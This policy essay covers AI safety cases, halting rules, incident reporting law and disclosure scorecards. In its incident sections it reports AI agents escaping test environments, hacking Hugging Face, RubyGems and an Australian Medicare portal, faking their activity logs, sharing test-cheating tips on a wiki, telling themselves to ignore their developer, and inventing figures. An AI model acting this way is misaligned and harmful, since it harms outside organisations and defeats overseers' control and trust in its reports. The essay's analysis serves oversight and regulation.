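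A real company could follow the same steps by asking its supplier for a component case, listing the hazards in its own setting, and checking which of the supplier's claims still hold there. If a claim does not hold, or the supplier offers no case, the company can add its own controls or use the agent for fewer tasks. For example, RobotCorp might let the agent write the software for a status display but not for the brakes.

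Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers do not currently make component cases available, so most customers would have to rely on controls that work even if the model is untrustworthy. An overseer can hold the customer responsible for explaining its own use of the model, but should ask the supplier to explain the model's training and testing, because only the supplier can do so.

The trial also raises doubts about treating documents as proof. AI can now produce a coherent safety case that no human understands, so the existence of one is weaker evidence for an overseer than it used to be. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the person who approves a system should show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and should list what they do not understand. They devised tests for this but had no one take them. Their evidence that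 the method works comes from two scenarios they analysed themselves.

### Halt, restrict or proceed

If a developer has no adequate safety case, the overseer can halt the system, restrict it to lower-risk uses, or let it proceed and record the gap. The best choice depends on how likely serious harm is and how much would be lost by delaying.

Suppose a full release would bring benefits worth 100 during the time a developer takes to write its safety case, and a restricted release would bring 30. Serious harm would be a loss of 10,000, and restricting the release makes the harm one-tenth as likely.

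| Chance of serious harm from a full release | Proceed | Restrict | Halt | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 25 | 0 | Proceed |
| 2% | −100 | 10 | 0 | Restrict |
| 10% | −900 | −70 | 0 | Halt |

In this example, proceeding is best below about 0.8%, and halting is best above 3%. If the developer bore only a tenth of the harm, a full release would be its best option up to almost 8%, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the developer.

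The overseer does not know the real probability of harm, because the missing safety case was meant to estimate it. It has to choose a default based on facts it can observe, such as how much computing power the developer used, what the model can access, and whether anyone could reverse the harm.

For the most capable new models, I would not want an overseer to allow a full release with only a note in a register.

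Halting is the safer default if the developer has no safety case, but a small, monitored release may be enough if the case has a specific gap. For ordinary business software, the overseer can usually let the system run, record the gap and set a deadline.

The default should also depend on what is missing. If a planned change has made a safety case out of date, the overseer can put the change on hold and let the old version keep running, as the offshore regulator does. If a case leaves out one hazard, the overseer can bar the uses where that hazard arises. For example, the refund agent could keep issuing refunds but lose access to customers' addresses.

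### The argument against halting

No agreed standard sets how much proof is enough to lift a halt. Buhl and colleagues give an example in which a risk is unacceptable if the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period of a deployment. If that period is a year, the two figures differ by a factor of 10,000. Both are only illustrations, but a developer could meet the looser threshold and still exceed the stricter one by a wide margin.

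Testing cannot establish such low probabilities. Showing with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in ten million years would take about 30 million years of operation without the event. The developer therefore has to rely on arguments, and experts may disagree about them. METR's review of the February report is an awkward example for supporters of halting, because a strict rule would have blocked a model that METR considered very low-risk.

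Delay is another drawback. Six months' notice is reasonable for an oil platform that will operate for decades, but it could be longer than the time between two AI models, and rivals can use that time to get ahead. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. It wants all labs to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass agreed thresholds, but it has not specified the first threshold or how to pass it.

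Each point has a reasonable reply. The offshore regulator asks whether the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which does not require one agreed number. Its expectations have become clearer as it has judged more cases. An AI regulator could publish its decisions and reasons so that later developers know what to expect, though the first few developers would still face considerable uncertainty.

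The February example also supports restriction more than unrestricted release. METR was reassured partly because nobody had reported the model automating a key field after its release. A limited release could have produced some of that evidence with fewer people exposed.

Developers can shorten the delay by writing the safety case while they train the model. OpenAI has shown that a leading company can survive a short halt, though a six-month halt would be much harder to survive. According to the Japanese report, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation.

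A rule that applies to every developer in a market removes most of the advantage of skipping a safety case there. But it cannot bind a foreign developer that uses its model internally and sells nothing in that market. This objection is the hardest to answer, and it is a reason to seek international agreement on halts for the most dangerous systems.

### When the overseer does not answer

The overseer may not respond after a developer files its safety case, so a rule needs a default for this too. Under the offshore regime, the operator has to wait until the regulator accepts its case, whereas REACH lets a chemical company go ahead if it hears nothing for three weeks.

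American chemicals law has tried both approaches. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it started making a new chemical. The EPA could extend this period to 180 days. If it took no action before the period ended, the company could begin.

The company did not have to test the chemical first. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA could demand tests, but it generally had to show first that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without data. Its reviews had still led to some action to reduce risks for more than 3,500 of about 32,000 new chemicals. For the rest, an outsider could not easily tell whether the EPA had judged a chemical safe or had lacked the evidence to object.

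Congress reversed the default in 2016. The EPA must now rule on the risk of each new chemical before a company may start making it. If the agency has too little information, it must issue an order that restricts or bans the chemical as far as necessary to protect people and the environment. If it misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the decision.

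The drawback has been delay. The Government Accountability Office later found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. A company with a harmless chemical could wait a long time through no fault of its own, and a refund did little to make up for a lost season of sales.

An AI regulator would face the same choice. If it receives 25 safety cases a year and can review ten, treating its silence as approval lets 15 systems a year through without review. Developers might also learn to file very long documents at busy times. Treating silence as refusal instead creates a queue of 30 cases after two years, which would take three years to review. A government could then halt AI releases by underfunding the regulator, without having to defend a ban.

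California's SB 53 has no approval step, so there is no queue. For ordinary systems, this is probably acceptable if the regulator later checks a random sample.

If the regulator misses its review deadline for one of the most capable models, it could allow the developer to release the model to a limited number of users, unless it has identified a specific danger that justifies a halt. The regulator would still have to make a decision before a full release. Until then, the public register should show "not yet reviewed" so that customers do not mistake the regulator's silence for approval.

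## Incidents that nobody reports

A regulator can accept a safety case that later turns out to be wrong, and an incident is often the first evidence of the mistake. But incidents do not happen on a schedule, so a regulator that receives no reports cannot tell from that alone whether companies had no incidents, failed to detect them, decided that the legal definition did not cover them, or concealed them.

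Suppose AI agents break out of their test environments 40 times in a year. If companies detect half of these cases, a tenth of the detected cases meet the legal definition of an incident, and companies report half of those, the regulator receives one report.

The regulator would receive two reports if every company became honest, and also two if detection were perfect. It would receive ten if the definition of a reportable incident covered every break-out. A regulator that assumes companies are hiding incidents may therefore put most of its effort into the wrong problem.

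California's first annual summary of incident reports is due in January 2027. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A total of zero reports in the summary would not show whether anyone is complying.

### What companies must report, and how soon

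Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that this definition was designed for AI *systems*, meaning products set up for some use, and that legislators did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. The definition does not mention a model breaking into another company's computers. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so stolen data might not count.

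The Commission's guidelines fill this gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. So does the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Neither document binds the courts, but the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules and says it will follow its own guidelines.

The code also gives its signatories, including OpenAI, fixed deadlines for a first report.

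| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | No fixed point |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company learns that its model was involved |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days | Same |
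| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief |

SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and three require that harm has already happened. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. A catastrophe counts if it involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

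The shorter deadline in New York's RAISE Act applies only to incidents that qualify. If an agent hacked a company without injuring anyone, the incident probably wouldn't qualify there either, so the developer would have no deadline for reporting it.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI reported the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, although it could have argued that the wording of the Act didn't require it to. Nobody died, the attack damaged no physical property, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law.

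The duty to report therefore depended on the Commission's reading of "serious cybersecurity breach". Its guidelines give two examples: cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, which means copying them out of a secure environment. The Institute for Law and AI argues that "self" shows the model can be the attacker as well as the target.

It was also unclear whether the Act covered the models. Broadly, the Act applies to models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The institute thinks Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including what the internal model did. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for not reporting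 the incident.

An official from California's emergency office told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The closest reportable category under SB 53 is probably deception, since some agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but that exclusion does not obviously cover a hacking test. Even so, the developer would have had to judge whether catastrophic risk had materially increased, and engineers acting in good faith could easily disagree about that.

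It is unclear how early OpenAI could have reported the problem. The company had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, but limited outside investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or fixed its causes.

### The German wiki

For about two months in the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board, where they shared tips on cheating in their tests. They left roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September.

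OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not address the claim about executives.

The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The code's deadlines for security breaches and serious harm therefore do not clearly apply, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The case would not qualify as reportable in California either, unless the agents' conduct met the test for deception.

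Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU anyway. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Perhaps OpenAI sent something that the Commission does not count as a formal report. The Commission could prevent such confusion by publishing one line per report with the company, date and type of incident.

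### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

RubyGems distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May 2026, a member of its security team announced a major attack involving hundreds of packages, and RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts. Four months later, on 11 September, three of the wiki researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents.

Their evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. The programmer Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that many packages had "oai" in their names or author details and retrieved files with tricks that the wiki agents had also used. Some packages tried to steal API keys, which work like passwords for software, through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until July. Nobody has established whether they succeeded.

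Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that OpenAI began investigating the researchers' claims. The company later said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report.

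If the researchers are right, the incident looks like a cybersecurity breach, which the code requires companies to report within five days, but OpenAI may not have had to report anything if its own account is right. Even if a report was required, the five days start only when a company learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI had not missed the deadline in May if it did not connect its agents with the attack until September. Willison sees two explanations for OpenAI's silence towards RubyGems and considers both bad: OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the other incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems.

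In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. The EU's category for fundamental rights covers only breaches of EU law, so an incident involving Australian patients' data might not qualify. The cybersecurity category is again the most likely fit. European regulators would have good reason to want a report, because the same model might be running in Europe.

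All these incidents began before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its power to fine. The duty to report had by then applied for a year. It is unclear whether the Commission can fine a company for a failure to report that began before that date and continued after it.

Outsiders played a large part in exposing these cases. Hugging Face alerted OpenAI to the first, and independent researchers published the second and third. Nobody can tell from the public record how many incidents left no trace that an outsider could find.

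### How the Commission has responded

The Commission has relied on its power to request information. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The first requests went to the providers of the most advanced models and covered, among other topics, whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

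A formal request avoids much of the argument over definitions. A company can plausibly say that it did not consider an incident "serious", but it has no such excuse for ignoring a direct question, and the Commission can fine it for not answering or for giving incomplete information. Companies face no such fine for ignoring informal questions. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of the members said the company refused to answer.

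*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Some lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption does cover testing, a company could lose control of a model in a test, as OpenAI did, without having to report it to the EU.

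### What is wrong with California's rule

Governor Newsom's September order asks state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, including a new definition of a critical safety incident. In its own recommendations, the Institute for Law and AI identifies three defects in the current law.

Three features of SB 53 limit the usefulness of its incident reports. The first is the law's definition of a reportable incident. Second, even when an incident meets that definition, the report contains very little. The developer has to date the incident, describe it in a "short and plain" way, explain why it qualifies and state whether the model was in internal use. SB 53 does not authorise the emergency office to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. Third, the state cannot pass a report to other developers whose systems might fail in the same way.

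The institute also criticises a loophole in the regular summaries of risk from internal use. A developer that assesses risk less thoroughly can report less. If one developer runs ten tests on its internal agents and finds two problems, while another runs one test and finds none, the second developer sends the more reassuring summary.

The institute would replace these summaries with quarterly reports on a fixed list of risks. A developer that had not examined a risk would have to say so or leave a visible gap. If a risk substantially exceeded the level last reported, the developer would also have to update the state within 24 hours.

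For incidents, the institute proposes triggers that people can observe. A developer would have to report any of the following, whether or not harm resulted:

- Someone or something gains access to unreleased model weights, changes them or copies them out without permission.
- A model gets round its developer's controls.
- A model carries out a cyberattack on its own.
- Critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption.

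These duties would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. It is not publicly known whether the internal model in the Hugging Face breach was above SB 53's computing threshold.

Wider reporting triggers could discourage companies from looking for incidents, so the institute would also require them to maintain "reasonable incident detection procedures". OpenAI could hardly object to the principle, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* already has a section on detecting such incidents and reporting them externally.

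Deciding what "reasonable" means is difficult. One option is to stage harmless break-outs without warning the monitoring team. If the team catches seven out of ten and the company reports three real incidents that year, the true number was probably about four. Real agents may hide better than staged ones, so this estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. A company that catches only one staged break-out in ten has clearly not met the duty.

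An outside auditor could run such a test. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law requires none.

### Five remedies for missing reports

| Remedy | Cause of silence it addresses | What it might have changed in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable triggers | Narrow definition | California would have received a report on Hugging Face | New kinds of failure may not be on the list |
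| Near-miss reports | Narrow definition | The wiki case would probably have qualified | The developer decides what counts |
| Periodic nil reports | Failure to look, concealment | OpenAI would have had to make a statement covering May and June | A careless search can produce an honest but false zero |
| Heavier treatment of incidents that outsiders expose | Failure to look, concealment | OpenAI would have had more reason to search its logs for RubyGems | It may punish bad luck, and it makes hiding more valuable |
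| Leniency for companies that report | Concealment | OpenAI might have disclosed the wiki case earlier | It does nothing about undetected incidents |

Observable triggers could produce far too many reports. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each bypasses a control 20 times a month, that is 240,000 incidents a year. The company could file individual reports when an agent reaches an outside system or a model's weights, and give totals for the rest in its quarterly report.

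Under the institute's proposal for near misses, a developer would report any event that it believes bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. This avoids legal uncertainty, because the developer knows what it believes, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a company that stayed silent had been worried. Near-miss reports therefore work better as an addition to observable triggers than as a substitute for them.

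If quarterly nil reports had been required, OpenAI would have had to either disclose in July what its agents did to RubyGems and the Medicare portal in the previous quarter, or sign a statement that it had searched for incidents and found none. If it had signed and the researchers had then published their evidence, the regulator could have asked OpenAI to show how it had searched.

The fourth remedy needs care, because a company can miss an incident despite looking properly. When an outsider exposes an incident, the regulator could presume that the company knew about it from the day it first appeared in the company's logs. The company could rebut this by showing what it had searched and when. If it knew and said nothing, it would face the full penalty. If it had not searched properly, it would face a smaller penalty for poor detection, and if it had made a reasonable search, it would only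 have to fix the gap. Both of Willison's explanations for the silence about RubyGems could then lead to a finding, without the regulator having to prove what the company knew. This works only if companies keep their logs, and the institute suggests that they preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

Someone outside the company also has to look for incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors with access to non-public information review a company after a serious incident. It also calls for legal protection for auditors and for safety researchers who act in good faith.

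### Why leniency need not weaken deterrence

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a regulator can encourage violators to report themselves without making violations more attractive. It does this by setting the fine for those who report slightly below what they would pay, on average, if they stayed silent.

Suppose the fine for an incident is 40 and the regulator discovers one in four unreported incidents. Staying silent costs a company 10 on average, so it won't report if it must then pay the full 40. If it pays only 9 for a reported incident, it reports, and having an incident still costs it almost as much as before. For every 100 incidents, the regulator now learns of all of them instead of 25. It collects 900 in fines instead of 1,000, but it can concentrate its investigations on the companies that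 have not reported.

However, the regulator does not control every consequence. Suppose customers' reaction also costs a company 5 whenever an incident becomes known. Silence then costs a quarter of 45, or 11.25, while reporting costs 9 + 5 = 14, so the company stays silent again. The regulator would have to cut the fine for companies that report to below 6.25, or keep the reports confidential, as California does.

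Leniency also fails if the regulator discovers too few incidents. If it finds only one in 20, silence costs a company 2.25 on average, while reporting costs 5 even with no fine. Raising the fine for concealed incidents from 40 to 120 increases the average cost of silence to 6.25, so a company would report if the fine for a reported incident were below 1.25. Leniency and heavier fines for concealment therefore work better together than either does alone.

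The EU currently offers companies very little in return for reporting incidents. Under the code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not protect the company from penalties for the incident. The Institute for Law and AI suggests that the AI Office could promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. It also mentions a full "safe harbour", which protects the reporter from sanctions, and points to aviation as the model.

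### What aviation offers to pilots who report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. (California has the same problem if it cannot pass one developer's report to another.)

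The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has therefore run the scheme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details and sends the reporter a receipt.

A pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report within ten days, even if the FAA learns of the breach another way. The FAA can still record the violation. To qualify, the breach must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation of the rules during the previous five years.

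NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It has used them to send thousands of warnings about hazards. Nobody can say how many accidents this prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. NASA cautions that people choose whether to report, so the totals do not show how often a problem occurs.

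Airlines have a separate scheme, which is closer to what an AI company would need. The FAA will forgo a fine if an airline discloses an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation immediately and fixes the cause. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but kept flying them with an FAA supervisor's approval. Some of the aircraft had cracks. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million the following year, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. An AI regulator should likewise make leniency depend on stopping the dangerous activity, and check that it has stopped.

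Anonymity would be harder to arrange in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so readers could easily guess which one had lost control of a large group of agents. A confidential scheme for individual staff could still be valuable. An engineer who had misconfigured a test environment could report the mistake to a neutral body, and so could a colleague whose managers wanted to keep it quiet.

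The pilots' waiver doesn't cover accidents, which airlines must report anyway. A sensible version for AI would likewise offer leniency for near misses and minor breaches, but require reports when a model gets into someone else's systems.

### Do harsh rules drive incidents underground?

Critics of adverse defaults can argue that companies will respond to larger penalties by hiding incidents better. Companies might keep fewer logs, route sensitive discussions through lawyers or stop inviting outside investigators.

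Suppose, as before, that the fine is 40 for a concealed incident and 9 for a reported one, and ignore how customers react. If a company can spend 3 on concealment to lower the chance of discovery from one in four to one in ten, hiding the incident has an expected cost of 3 + 4 = 7. That is less than 9, so the company hides it. If the regulator doubles the fine for concealed incidents to 80, the expected cost of hiding rises to 3 + 8 = 11, and the company reports. But if the regulator also doubles the fine for reported incidents to 18, the company goes back to hiding.

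The objection is therefore strongest against rules that punish all incidents more harshly, including those that companies report. A rule that raises only the penalty for silence usually encourages reporting, but it can fail when a company is able to make discovery unlikely. If the company could spend 6 to cut the chance of discovery to one in 50, hiding the incident would cost 7.6 on average, even with the fine at 80, and the company would hide it. The regulator then has to make concealment harder by protecting whistleblowers and treating the destruction of logs as a serious breach.

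The best evidence I know of comes from American environmental law. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This supports combining pressure with leniency. But those companies dealt with an established regulator that could inspect their sites, so AI companies may respond less.

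Some of the feared losses would also be smaller than they look. The researchers who exposed the wiki and RubyGems cases worked from traces on public websites, so OpenAI could not have stopped them by withdrawing cooperation. The more serious risk is that companies stop inviting investigators such as METR, who depend on permission. A regulator with its own power to investigate would not need that permission.

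### OpenAI's own deadlines

OpenAI was not required to publish most of what the public now knows about its agents' misbehaviour. On 16 September 2026, it announced a voluntary procedure for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that developers did not intend, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

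Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. Security concerns and legal obligations can delay the release of details in any case.

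The framework covers much more than the law does. In one of the first six cases, an unreleased model left itself notes, including instructions to ignore messages from its developer. In another, a model searched for exposed API keys and then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Neither case injured anyone, so a California regulator would probably never have heard of either. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

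The deadlines are weakest for incidents involving third parties, where they matter most. The Hugging Face, wiki, RubyGems and Medicare cases were all of this kind, so they would probably have gone on the slowest track, which has no published time limit. The EU's code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and it could fix much of this problem by promising to issue one within five days.

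An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership. That may be of little use to the employees who said executives had told them to keep quiet about the wiki. The framework also cannot help with a case that nobody at OpenAI notices.

Because the framework is voluntary, outsiders can't tell how many cases OpenAI has reviewed and decided not to publish. Each quarter, OpenAI could report how many cases were flagged, published, rejected and still under review. Readers could then ask why none had been published if staff had flagged 30, or how thoroughly staff had looked if they had flagged none.

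Other developers have little reason to copy the framework while readers judge companies by the number of incidents they admit.

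## How scorecards treat undisclosed information

Public scorecards could give companies a better reason to disclose, because customers and journalists see rankings more often than they read incident reports. A scorecard combines dozens of disclosures into one number or grade, so its designers have to decide how to score items a company leaves undisclosed.

### One company under three scoring rules

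Suppose a scorecard has 100 safety indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release. One company discloses that it satisfies 45 and fails 15, and says nothing about the other 40.

If a company discloses information on 60 of a scorecard's 100 indicators and satisfies 45 of them, its score depends on how the scorecard treats the 40 blanks. Counting every blank as zero gives the company 45 out of 100. Leaving blanks out gives it 45 out of 60, or 75%, which amounts to assuming that it satisfies 30 of the 40 indicators it said nothing about. The scorecard could also publish *bounds*, the lowest and highest scores that fit what the company has disclosed. Here the bounds are 45, if the company fails all 40, and 85, if it satisfies all 40.

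Now suppose the company deletes ten of its 15 admissions from its website. Its systems are exactly as safe as before.

| Scoring rule | Before | After | Effect of deleting the admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks count as zero | 45 | 45 | None |
| Blanks left out | 75% | 90% | Gain of 15 percentage points |
| Bounds | 45 to 85 | 45 to 95 | Higher maximum, same minimum |

Leaving blanks out of the score rewards silence, and a company that deleted all 15 admissions of failure would score 100%. Counting blanks as zero removes that reward, but the company gets the same score whether it admits a failure or hides it. Since an admission can also bring bad publicity, the company still does better by hiding the failure.

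The effect of bounds depends on how people read them. When the company deletes its admissions, its score rises from 65 to 70 for someone who takes the midpoint but stays the same for someone who looks only at the minimum.

### An index that measures disclosure itself

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. A developer that does not publish how much water it used in training gets a zero for that indicator. The zero is accurate because the index measures transparency, but readers cannot infer from it how much water the developer used.

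Some indicators award a point for disclosing results, even bad ones. IBM published seven risk scores for its model, ranging from 0.81 to 0.87 on a scale where higher is better. Under the index's definition of the relevant indicator, worse scores would have earned the same point.

Other indicators award a point only if a company follows a certain practice, so an honest "no" scores the same as silence. Mistral's model in the 2024 index had open weights, so anyone could download it. Its model in the 2025 index did not, and Mistral lost the point even though it disclosed this.

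Developers can also earn a point by saying they lack the information and naming the organisation that has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, they generally earn the point by explaining the restriction. This is reasonable, though a company could presumably ask a supplier to include such a clause.

A plain refusal to disclose information scores no points. Anthropic's entry describes the information for 27 indicators as proprietary, and Amazon acknowledges not disclosing information for 33. These statements are more useful than blanks because they show that the company did not overlook the question. A scorecard could easily record them separately as "declined".

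### Companies that did not submit a report

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own transparency, and seven did. The team used public information to write reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score.

The index therefore counts a blank answer as zero but leaves out many of the companies that declined to take part. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14 points, while Apple does not appear in the ranking. One company declined, saying that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to other businesses.

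The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Part of the reason is that companies used their reports to publish new information. The seven may also have been more open to begin with. To check this, the team looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as terms of use. The companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is much smaller than the overall one, which suggests that writing a report made a big difference to the score, although six indicators are a small sample.

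A zero can also mean that the researchers missed something. The team had an AI agent repeat its search for the six companies without reports. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the human researchers had missed, and for an average of eight, it missed information that they had found. The team checked the agent's results for irrelevant material and then used both sets.

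Every company, including those that had not submitted a report, could then respond to its draft scores. These exchanges raised scores by an average of almost ten points, so a scorecard produced without this step may understate what companies disclose.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. But the two averages are hard to compare, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and several others became stricter.

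The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time and averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025, only five or six points below their 2024 average. Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72.

Cases where a company stopped disclosing something specific are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the size of its training data, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed that information in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

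### A safety grade that partly measures silence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on safety, so undisclosed information is harder to interpret. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. Each company's overall grade is an average of its area grades.

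The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, so each had to decide how to treat missing evidence. They disagreed when they graded governance. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F. Alibaba Cloud got a D−, even though the experts cited a case of retaliation against a whistleblower.

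The same three companies and Alibaba Cloud also got an F for risk assessment, where the Future of Life Institute found "little to no substance to assess". They may not have tested their models for dangerous capabilities, or they may have done so and published very little. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, but it still says in its summary that Mistral came last "on safety".

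Mistral's low grade partly reflects poor safety, because its models did badly on benchmarks run by outsiders, which do not depend on what Mistral publishes. The F for risk assessment means only that Mistral has not shown that it assesses risks well. A reader who sees only the overall grade can't tell how much of it reflects poor safety and how much reflects missing information.

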